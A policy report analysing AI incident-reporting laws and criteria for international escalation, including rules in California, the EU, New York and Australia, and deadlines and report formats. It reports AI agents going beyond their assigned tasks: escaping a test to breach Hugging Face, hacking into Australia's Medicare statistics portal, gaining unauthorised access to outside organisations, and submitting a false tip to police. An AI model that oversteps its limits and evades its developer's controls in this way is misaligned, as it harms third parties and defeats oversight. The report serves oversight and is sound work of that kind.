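This is unsurprising given the definition. There were no reports of deaths or injuries, and nothing suggested damage near $1 billion, so only the deception clause was left. To use it, the state would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI itself, that the test was not designed to provoke such deception, and that the agents' behaviour revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could perhaps argue all this about agents that escaped from a test, but a company would be unlikely to read the clause as clearly requiring a report.

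Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, says it was a mistake that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The Hugging Face incident was not isolated. TechRadar counted roughly 30 cases, disclosed by four AI companies between July and October 2026, in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. About half of them reached an outside party. Yet Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the state laws. Companies may therefore not have reported any of these cases under California's law, even though it is in force and carries fines of up to $1 million per violation.

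### The Hugging Face breach in the EU

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach. Whether Article 55 required it to do so is unclear, for three reasons.

The harm may not be on the Act's list. The breach caused no death or injury and did not disrupt critical infrastructure. Fischer and Presta doubt that it infringed fundamental rights or did serious harm to property. The Commission can cite its guidance on cybersecurity breaches, but a court would not have to follow that guidance.

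The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Lawyers argue that the breach happened during exempt testing. A Commission official replied that the rules apply only once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico expects this broad reading to lead to legal disputes.

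The official's reading makes sense as policy, because an untested model that escapes may be more dangerous than one on the market. But the reading has less support in the text. The exception for real-world conditions seems meant for planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had not planned to test its agents on Hugging Face.

Finally, the duties in Article 55 begin when a developer places a model on the market. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. That may not exempt the whole breach, because Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved, alongside an internal prototype. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU in July, Article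 55 applied to at least that model.

All 27 EU member states are subject to the same Act, but its wording does not settle whether a company had to report this breach. If every country adopted identical laws, they would all face the same uncertainty. Governments might make more progress by reviewing past cases together, such as Hugging Face and the visa forms, and writing down which ones each would expect to be told about.

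### Where the EU investigation stands

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Later that month, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission says it called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped control.

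On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent requests for information, according to Constantin's account of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

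On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. Three days later, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists that the companies had answered the earlier requests and the AI Office was analysing the answers. Asked what might follow, she said that the first step is always a request for information and that opening investigations is also possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her answer suggests that the Commission had not yet opened a formal investigation.

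Fischer and Presta still wrote on 30 November that the AI Office had opened one, but they drew on the Euronews report from October. The Commission had found no infringement and imposed no penalty when Hardwareluxx covered the requests, and neither of the November accounts mentions one. The AI Office can fine companies for incomplete or misleading answers, and if the answers are not enough it can evaluate the models itself, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

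The Commission's new questions show how little it had learned from the reports it received. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which took place in Europe, which models caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. Virkkunen said that companies must always report incidents and that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

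A second case supports her point. According to The Next Web, OpenAI also filed an EU report on agents that had taken over a German wiki, but outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, had found the takeover. A broader definition would not have helped until somebody noticed what the agents were doing.

### The same breach under the other rules

The RAISE Act and SB 315 were not yet in force in July, but their definitions are so close to California's that the result would probably have been the same. The federal guidance did not exist yet either, but the incident fits its definition. The agents went beyond the task OpenAI had set, got past its controls and reached another company. The breach was therefore a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. Under the guidance, OpenAI would have reported it voluntarily to NIST and the NSA.

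China's Interim Measures would not have applied to an internal test by an American company. If a Chinese provider's agents had done the same, the breach would fit the category of AI-generated cyberattacks in the emergency guidelines, which are not binding.

Governments relying on formal reports would thus have known very different things about the breach depending on their jurisdiction. The EU received a report under a duty that lawyers dispute, while California's law did not require one. Both learned of the breach anyway because the companies made it public.

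### GovAI's proposals

Zaheed Kara's brief for GovAI starts from this weakness. The public learned of the recent incidents from AI companies, their victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Kara makes seven recommendations for the US states and the EU:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
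3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for the agent.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

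The first two would change the answers in the table by making the Hugging Face breach clearly reportable in both California and the EU, and each could keep its own penalties, deadlines and regulator. The third addresses a gap that remains after a company has reported, because EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation. OpenAI did allow one after the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI says such voluntary investigations were limited in scope and left important questions open. The fourth would help with cases like the German wiki, where the developer did not find its own agents.

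In August 2026, OpenAI proposed a narrower change to California's SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The change would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not the visa applications, because the model bypassed no security and took no confidential information. Nor would it cover another Anthropic model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Hoefer also describes.

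### The case for narrow definitions

California's legislators deliberately chose a narrow law. A California Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor", SB 1047, and describes its approach as very light-touch, relying mainly on transparency. The veto of SB 1047 supports that choice, since a narrow law in force brings in more reports than a broad bill that never becomes law.

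Companies also need to know in advance what the state can punish them for. The federal definition includes actions that compromise an operator's "implicit" policies, and whether something counts as a near miss depends on what was "reasonably foreseeable". This wording works in voluntary guidance, where a company that is unsure can share what it knows. If a mistake could cost $1 million, companies would probably argue over the wording or report too much to be safe.

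A broad duty may also make reports less candid. A useful report includes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would value the same details. A company that has to send many such reports has a reason to let its lawyers write them, or to search less thoroughly for incidents. GovAI's safe harbour is meant to reduce this risk, and the EU's Code already states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

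The worry that officials would receive too many reports to handle is weaker, at least for incidents that reach outsiders. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations, according to Hardwareluxx, or about one in 47,000 runs. The review probably missed some incidents that a broader definition would include, because Anthropic disclosed the visa applications only in October. The TechRadar piece puts the real total at more than 80 cases, against the roughly 30 that the four companies disclosed. Even 80 cases in four months would mean about 20 reports a month, which a modest office could read. There could be far more near misses inside companies, but nobody has published a reliable count.

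Formal reports need not carry all of this information. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates the formal notification of qualifying incidents from a continuous exchange of safety knowledge between companies, researchers and governments. Companies could share most near misses through that exchange without penalties. But a purely voluntary exchange would probably miss the cases that embarrass companies most.

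A law could set a precise reporting trigger that does not depend on harm, such as an agent under test reaching a system outside its test environment without permission. Engineers can usually establish this from network logs, without first deciding whether the agent was deceptive, whether an attacker had instructed it or how close it came to a catastrophe. The Hugging Face and visa-form cases would both qualify. Each government could add this trigger to its own law and leave the rest of its definition as it is.

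## When should a national incident be raised with other governments?

A government that learns of an AI incident must decide whether to tell other governments. If it passes on every report, they will soon stop reading them, and if it waits until it is certain, they may hear too late to act. Laws such as California's SB 53 only specify when a company must inform its own authorities. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no operational criteria for when one government should alert others, and proposed eight. They took much of the design from public health.

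### The model in public health

Under the International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, 196 states have agreed to warn the World Health Organization (WHO) about outbreaks that may cross borders. Annex 2 of the regulations tells national officials when to do so. Four diseases are always notifiable, however mild the outbreak looks: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. For everything else, officials answer four questions:

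- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A new pneumonia can therefore be notifiable because it is unusual and likely to spread, even if it has killed nobody and officials have not confirmed its cause.

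Gomez and colleagues call these regulations the most mature international system for notifying incidents. That judgement is about the regulations' design, and doesn't cover how often officials in two countries would answer the four questions alike or how often states notify late. There is reason to expect both inconsistent answers and late notifications. Officials can honestly disagree about what is "serious" or "unusual", and when they answer the question about trade, they are reminded of what a notification could cost their own country. Governments therefore have better reason to copy the structure of Annex 2 than to assume that states would comply with a copy.

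Nuclear safety has a simpler threshold. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states adopted a convention that requires notification of any nuclear accident whose radiological consequences could cross a border, however minor it is at home. The seven-level scale for nuclear events was introduced four years later to inform the public. A government can therefore warn others before anyone has agreed on how severe the accident is.

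### Eight criteria in sequence

Under the proposal for AI, officials go through the criteria in order and stop when an answer settles the case. The three possible results are "escalate" (mobilising an international response), "alert" (sending information or offering support) and "discard" (taking no international action).

1. Cause. Did an AI system help to cause the incident? If officials are fairly confident that it did not, they discard the case. If the evidence is thin, they keep it open for the time being and look for more.
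2. Scope. Do the rules exclude the field in which the system operates, such as defence? The authors recommend having no exclusions.
3. Immediate danger. Has an AI system given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model, with no confirmation that they are contained? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down? A single yes means escalate, even if nobody has been hurt.
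4. Pattern. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, officials add up the harm and assess the group as one incident.
5. Severity. Has harm of any one type, such as physical injury, financial loss or loss of privacy, reached level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. Spread. Has harm occurred in at least two countries? If so, escalate. If it is still spreading across a border, escalate when another country has to help contain it or when the harm is irreversible, and otherwise send an alert.
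7. Permanence. If the incident has stopped spreading, does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? If so, escalate.
8. Near miss. Would the event have reached level 4 or 5 if nobody had averted it, and could the same failure happen in other developers' systems or in other countries? If both are true, send an alert. If not, discard the case.

The questions about immediate danger serve the same purpose as the list of four diseases in Annex 2. For events not on that list, Annex 2 requires two yes answers, but this sequence requires only one. That makes the spread criterion too sensitive, because it sets no minimum level of harm. Taken literally, it would trigger an international mobilisation if a chatbot insulted one customer in Norway and another in Chile. Governments that adopt the sequence should add a minimum severity at this step.

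Officials also have to judge whether the affected country can cope by itself, and they can't work that out during the incident. States bound by the health regulations report every year on their surveillance and response capacities, using 35 indicators. Nothing similar exists for AI, so Gomez and colleagues propose a template that countries would fill in before an incident.

Officials judge permanence by estimating *D*, the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). They estimate it at four layers: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and repairing the wider damage to society. Suppose someone has poisoned a model's training data. Engineers may block the source within hours, so *D* is close to 0 at the first layer. But they may have to retrain the whole model, and people who believed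 its false answers may never hear a correction. If the developer can't regain control at all, *D* is 1 from the second layer onwards.

Officials can rarely estimate *D* well from first reports, so they start from the highest value that fits the evidence and lower it as they learn more. The reasoning comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that keeping one's options open is valuable in itself when damage is uncertain and may be irreversible. This is a sensible rule of caution, but the number adds little, because the criterion is a yes-or-no test and nobody has a method for deciding whether a loss of public trust is 0.4 or 0.7 irreversible.

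### One incident after six hours and after two days

Suppose a company in country A sells an AI agent that prepares drug orders for hospital pharmacies in A, B and C. On Monday, a hospital pharmacist in A notices that the agent has multiplied the dose of a heart drug by ten in several orders. One patient has already received the wrong dose and recovers after treatment. The pharmacist stops the other orders, any of which could have killed someone. The company switches the agent off at that hospital. It suspects that a local setting caused the error but can't rule out a fault in the agent.

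| Criterion | After six hours | After two days |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Probably the agent (medium confidence) | The agent, according to its logs (high confidence) |
| Scope | Included | Included |
| Immediate danger | No, the company can switch the agent off | No |
| Pattern | No related incident known | Yes, a hospital in B had the same errors eight days earlier, after the same update |
| Severity | Level 3, one patient needed treatment | At least level 4, two patients in B died: escalate |
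| Spread | Harm in one country, no sign of more | Not reached |
| Permanence | No lasting harm | Not reached |
| Near miss | Yes, the stopped orders could have killed, and B and C use the same agent: alert | Not reached |

The incident in country A warranted an alert on Monday afternoon. By Wednesday it warranted an escalation because of new evidence from country B, although nothing new had happened in A. After receiving the alert, B's health ministry asked its hospitals to check their records, and one found that the agent had caused two deaths that the hospital had attributed to human error.

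If the pharmacist had noticed only the one patient, there would have been no near miss, and A's officials would have discarded the case. B would probably have had no reason to check, so on Wednesday the criteria would still have led to "discard", with two people dead and the agent still running. Officials can't recognise an international pattern without information from abroad, and they often won't get it until somebody sends a first message. The threshold for an alert should therefore be much lower than the threshold for escalation, and a government that sends one should not have to prove anything.

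### The stress test

Gomez and colleagues ran ten documented incidents through the criteria. Five led to escalation and two to an alert, and the team discarded three.

| Incident | Result | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children, without consent | Escalate | Spread |
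| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Spread |
| A coding agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its work | Alert | Near miss |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | Cause |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Scope |
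| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | Cause |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated material | Escalate | Severity, as a group |
| A linked Russian network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severity, as a group |

The team discarded the ricin plot because no public evidence showed that AI had played a part. The accused was a qualified doctor who already knew some toxicology. When the team tried a variant in which an AI system was confirmed to have helped produce the ricin, they escalated it straight away as an immediate danger. The choice between doing nothing and mobilising other governments therefore depended on whether AI's involvement was confirmed. Indian investigators and OpenAI would hold the evidence, such as any ChatGPT records, and the investigators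 would be unlikely to share it.

Discarding the case also seems to conflict with the first criterion, under which officials should keep a case open when they have little evidence about AI's role. Gomez and colleagues ask whether officials need a "hold for investigation" status when they suspect a weapon of this kind. They do, because a government could then tell others that it was investigating possible AI involvement without claiming to have found any.

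The military case shows a similar gap between the rule and its application. The paper recommends excluding no fields, yet it discarded this case as out of scope despite rating its severity at 5, the highest in the set. The criteria as written would have led to escalation. Many states would refuse to discuss military systems through a civilian channel, so the paper suggests a way to refer such cases elsewhere.

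The severity scale worked badly for psychological harm and the Grok images. It measures tangible outcomes such as deaths and financial losses, and gives no extra weight to harm done to children. Both cases scored level 3 in several categories, but officials can't add scores across categories. The cases were escalated only because the harm had crossed borders.

Even the scores are uncertain. Gomez and colleagues say in their account of the testing that neither case reached level 4 in any category, but elsewhere in the paper they give the psychological harm an aggregate severity of 4 and the images 4 to 5. If one team can score the same incident differently, officials in different countries probably will too.

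The ten incidents were chosen to cover a range of risks and find difficult cases, so the share that escalated doesn't indicate how common such incidents are. The people who chose them also wrote and applied the criteria, without independent raters, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. No case had an agreed right answer, so the test can't yield an error rate. Journalists, companies or researchers had already documented the incidents, whereas a duty officer would have to decide from a few early reports. The test is useful for finding where the criteria fail. Testing whether the criteria produce consistent decisions would require officials from several countries to classify the same files separately.

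### Four ways to miss an incident

The team compared its criteria with the EU AI Act and SB 53 and identified three features of reporting rules that cause officials to miss incidents. Its later workshop paper, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, adds a fourth, which concerns harm that continues without a clear beginning or end.

The most serious of these features is the requirement to confirm harm first, which SB 53 applies even to stolen model weights. A developer can tell from its own systems that someone has copied the weights, but not what the thieves do with them in another country. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that the chance to intervene may have passed by the time anyone connects an attack to the stolen model.

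Gomez and colleagues would escalate an incident before harm occurs only if three conditions all hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and perhaps irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its effects. This is a good test because it explains why stolen weights belong on the list of immediate dangers and most software faults do not. The triggers still need more precise wording. Two experts could disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was "expert-level" help with a weapon, and they would have to settle it within hours.

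The trigger for loss of control is also ambiguous because it could depend on whether a developer is able to shut down its agents or on whether it is in control of them at the time. Take the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. If officials decided that OpenAI could shut down its agents, the breach would not count as an immediate danger. They might then issue only an alert, because other developers' agents could escape in the same way. If officials asked whether OpenAI was in control at the time, they might escalate at once, because a developer can't stop an escape it hasn't noticed, whatever controls it has. Governments should decide which test applies before the next breach.

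Reporting rules also miss incidents when officials assess each one alone. At the peak, Grok's users were generating about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. One image might rate level 2 or 3, and no single user was responsible for the whole. The pattern criterion lets officials group incidents that share a cause within a set period:

- about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model or training data;
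- about 60 days for similar circumstances, such as companion chatbots that draw users into the same kind of dependence;
- about 90 days for the same behaviour in different models, such as flattering users or inventing facts.

The longer periods allow time to notice a link between different companies' products. EU financial rules already group related incidents over a six-month period. But even 90 days would have been too short for the Russian campaign, because investigators connected its parts months or years later. The criteria provide no way to reopen an expired period.

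A company can usually check for a shared technical cause by itself. Finding the same behaviour in several companies' models requires data from all of them, so a regulator or another central body should do it. Company data would not have been enough to uncover the Russian campaign, because three of its four incidents left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors found the links between the incidents. An office that watches for patterns in AI incidents therefore needs a working connection to its country's intelligence service as well as to AI companies.

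The wording of a threshold can also cause delays. To apply the EU AI Act's category for infringements of fundamental rights, someone has to know which legal obligations are relevant and what would infringe each of them. That is a reasonable task for a court, but not for a duty officer on a night shift. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance. For instance, a government could decide to treat it as a suspected infringement if a benefits system suddenly rejects one ethnic group's applications at twice the usual rate. Such a substitute would miss some real infringements, so it should prompt a warning without replacing the legal test.

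### Continuing harm and tolerance levels

Some harm has no starting date. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed signs of psychosis or mania. The figure does not show that ChatGPT caused their condition, and it may be impossible to tell whether it did in any one case. But if chatbots worsen such conditions, the harm is continuous and occurs wherever people use them.

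The eight criteria work badly for such harm. Once officials have established that it exists in several countries, the spread criterion is always met. If they escalate permanently, escalation becomes meaningless, but if they don't, they may overlook a sharp deterioration.

Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud every month and raise the alarm when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. For AI, companies and governments would first agree on what to count. Companies would then measure it continuously, and governments would set the level or rate of increase at which they must warn one another. If they set the tolerance for signs of psychosis or mania at 0.09 per cent of weekly users, for example, a rise from 0.07 to 0.09 per cent would prompt a warning even though no single event had occurred. OpenAI's figures imply about 800 million users, so that rise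 would mean 160,000 more people in a week.

The necessary data don't exist yet. OpenAI's figure is a one-off estimate of users. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations for signs that its model, Claude, was distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and mild forms in one in 50 to one in 70. The companies measure different things, and one counts users while the other counts conversations, so these figures can't show whose product does more harm. Without an agreed baseline, each company in effect decides how much is normal.

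A tolerance level could also make existing harm look acceptable. To avoid this, governments should use it only to decide when to contact one another, and leave national regulators free to act against harm below it. Governments would also need to track the number of people affected, because that number can double with a chatbot's user base while the rate stays the same. And when a company gets better at detecting distress, its measured rate will rise even if its users are no worse off, so it should report any change of method with its figures.

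## What must a cross-border report say, how fast, and to whom?

Even after one country decides to warn another, the warning can arrive late or reach an office that does not know what to do with it, and both happened to Australia in 2026.

Early on 19 June, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes data on Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through the public page, and retrieved both public and non-public files. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the responsible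 minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

OpenAI's security team had logged the breach by 12 August, during a review of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard four days later.

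OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct implications minor. But he also told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. OpenAI apologised on 29 September, saying "We also should have handled our response better", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

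OpenAI had access to the Australian government. Altman had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. But such a meeting does not replace a contact point, where somebody expects a warning and knows whom to call next.

### Three delays with three remedies

News reports usually give one figure for the delay, such as the 84 days between the date Albanese gave for the breach and the email. That figure combines two intervals with different causes. The time from event to detection depends on how well the developer monitors its own systems, while the time from detection to notification depends on what the developer chooses or is required to do once it knows. The figure also leaves out the time from notification to action, which depends mostly on the recipient.

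In a case inside the United States, Anthropic took much longer to discover an incident than to report it. On 18 July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or make purchases, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October.

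| Interval | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | 19 June to 12 August, at most 54 days | 18 July to 28 September, 72 days |
| Detection to notification | 12 August to 10 September, at least 29 days | 28 September to 7 October, 9 days |
| Notification to action | 10 to 15 September, between five and six days | 7 to 8 October, one day |

The action in the last row is taking the portal offline in the Australian case and a meeting with Anthropic in the Philadelphia case. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic had already stopped the automated test, so there was little left to contain in Philadelphia.

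The Philadelphia police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting". The delay was 81 days, and for 72 of them Anthropic did not know there was anything to report. A law that punished late reports would therefore have made little difference. A check on what the model was typing into strangers' websites might have caught the tip the same day. In the Medicare case, a reporting deadline could have shortened the delay by up to a month.

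The last interval is the shortest in both cases, but Australia's was long for a reason that is easy to fix. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, but the email arrived in an inbox that the centre evidently did not watch. It came at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday, and staff did not begin to validate the flaw until the following Monday. The flaw stayed open for 88 days after the agent used it, and anyone else who found it in that time could have used it too.

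### What starts the clock

A reporting clock is the time allowed between a defined starting event and a required report. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to report "without undue delay" but sets no specific number of hours or days. The EU's Code of Practice adds deadlines that vary with the type of harm, and the American state laws set their own.

| Rule | Time allowed | Starting event | Recipient |
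|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | AI Office |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | AI Office |
| EU Code: death | 10 days | Same | AI Office |
| EU Code: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Same | AI Office |
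| California, SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| California, SB 53: imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that the incident poses this risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (both from 2027) | 72 hours | In New York, the developer determines that an incident has occurred | State authorities |

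The starting event for New York follows the description that Governor Kathy Hochul's office gave when she signed the law.

The event that starts a reporting deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. A developer that learns on Monday that its model was involved in an event may need until Friday to determine whether the event meets a legal definition. The EU Code would start the clock on Monday, while a rule that waits for a determination would start it on Friday. Waiting for a determination also gives the developer a reason to investigate slowly. The EU Code reduces that incentive by covering cases in which a developer only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm.

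OpenAI's voluntary deadlines have an even weaker trigger. On 18 September, an Australian ministerial aide noted news reports that OpenAI would publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. If OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, it can choose when the six days start, so the deadline does not commit it to much.

Nobody has shown that any of these laws covered the Medicare breach, and the two that begin in 2027 could not have. Counted from 12 August, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August, the EU Code's five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach on 17 August, and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August. All three dates are at least two weeks before OpenAI's email. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic's nine days would have met California's ordinary deadline but missed New York's.

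The deadlines in the EU Code depend on the kind of harm, so a death allows more time than a power cut. That is reasonable for a domestic regulator, since establishing that a model contributed to a death can take longer than noticing a power cut. A deadline for warning another country would be better based on whether someone there still needs to act. In the Medicare case, the portal was still open to attack, so the warning should have gone out within hours. The Philadelphia tip no longer required action by the time Anthropic found it, so a few days' delay did no further damage.

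Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a flaw after it was detected and now take about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics. If the 10-hour figure is even roughly right, every reporting deadline in the table is too long for an unpatched flaw.

None of these deadlines covers one government notifying another. The EU Code sends reports to the AI Office, and SB 53 allows California's officials to pass reports they receive to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. A developer could therefore meet every deadline in the table without anyone telling the country whose systems its agent had entered. The health regulations give states 24 hours to report outbreaks, and governments need a similar deadline for AI warnings, starting when the first government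 receives a report.

### Australia's response

On 10 November the Australian government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the breach and accepted all of them. It did not publish the review itself, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and for cyber incidents caused by agents. The government also announced a new AI safety regulator that could penalise frontier AI companies. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the rules will include independent checks of these companies' models.

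These are still commitments, and the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that companies will have to notify the government "rapidly", but that the announcement does not define "rapidly", a notifiable "incident" or even a "frontier AI company". A parliamentary committee has since recommended clear reporting deadlines in its final report. When reporters asked Albanese whether the Medicare breach would have broken the proposed law, he did not answer directly. Drafters could use the breach as a test case, since a law written in response to it ought at least to make it reportable.

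The law should also cover what happens after a company reports. Even if OpenAI had promptly sent the same email to the same inbox on 13 August, the email might still have waited for the daily sweep. According to HeadTopics, Albanese said that national AI standards due by the end of 2026 would prescribe how companies must notify the government. Other countries could copy this part of the Australian response soonest.

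### The OECD's framework and a first warning

The OECD published a format for AI incident reports in February 2025, in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. It was meant to give countries a common approach that each could adapt to its own law. The framework has 29 criteria in eight groups:

- basic facts about the incident, such as its title, description and date;
- the type and severity of the harm;
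- the people affected and the OECD principles for AI that the incident bears on;
- the economic sector;
- the data and inputs;
- the AI model;
- the system's task, output and degree of autonomy;
- other information.

The OECD drew these criteria partly from databases that collect incidents after the fact, and they suit that purpose. If 40 countries filled in all 29 criteria, researchers could see whether failures cluster in hospitals or in systems with little human oversight. But a duty officer who has just learned that an agent broke into a portal has no use for the relevant OECD principle or a description of the training data, which the sender might need weeks to supply.

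A first warning needs most of the criteria in the first group, a short statement of the harm and enough detail to identify the model. It also needs facts about the response: whether the system is still running, who can stop it, what the recipient should do and whom to call. The OECD has no separate group for these facts. The other criteria can wait for a later report.

### An illustrative shared minimum report

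The following illustrative draft, which no government has adopted, shows how a US contact point might have warned its Australian counterpart on 13 August, the day after the latest date OpenAI could have logged the breach. It assumes that OpenAI already knew most of what it told Services Australia in September and that it had informed the US government, though no law clearly required it to.

| Field | Medicare portal |
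|---|---|
| 1. Sender, stage and date | US contact point. First warning, version 1. 13 August 2026 |
| 2. Person to call at any hour | A named engineer on OpenAI's security team, with a telephone number |
| 3. What happened | An AI agent entered a government statistics portal without permission and retrieved non-public files |
| 4. Did the AI system act without instructions? | Yes. Its task was to research medical spending |
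| 5. When it happened and when the developer found out | 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. Australian Eastern Standard Time. Found by 12 August |
| 6. AI system and developer | An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models |
| 7. Countries and systems reached | Australia: Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Failed attempt at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Others not yet checked |
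| 8. Harm: confirmed, ruled out or not yet checked | Confirmed: access to program files and settings. Personal information: checked, no evidence of access |
| 9. Is it still happening, and who can stop it? | No sign of continuing access. The flaw is still open, and Services Australia can close the portal |
| 10. What the recipient should do, and who may see this | Close the flaw and check the logs for other intruders. For officials handling the incident only |

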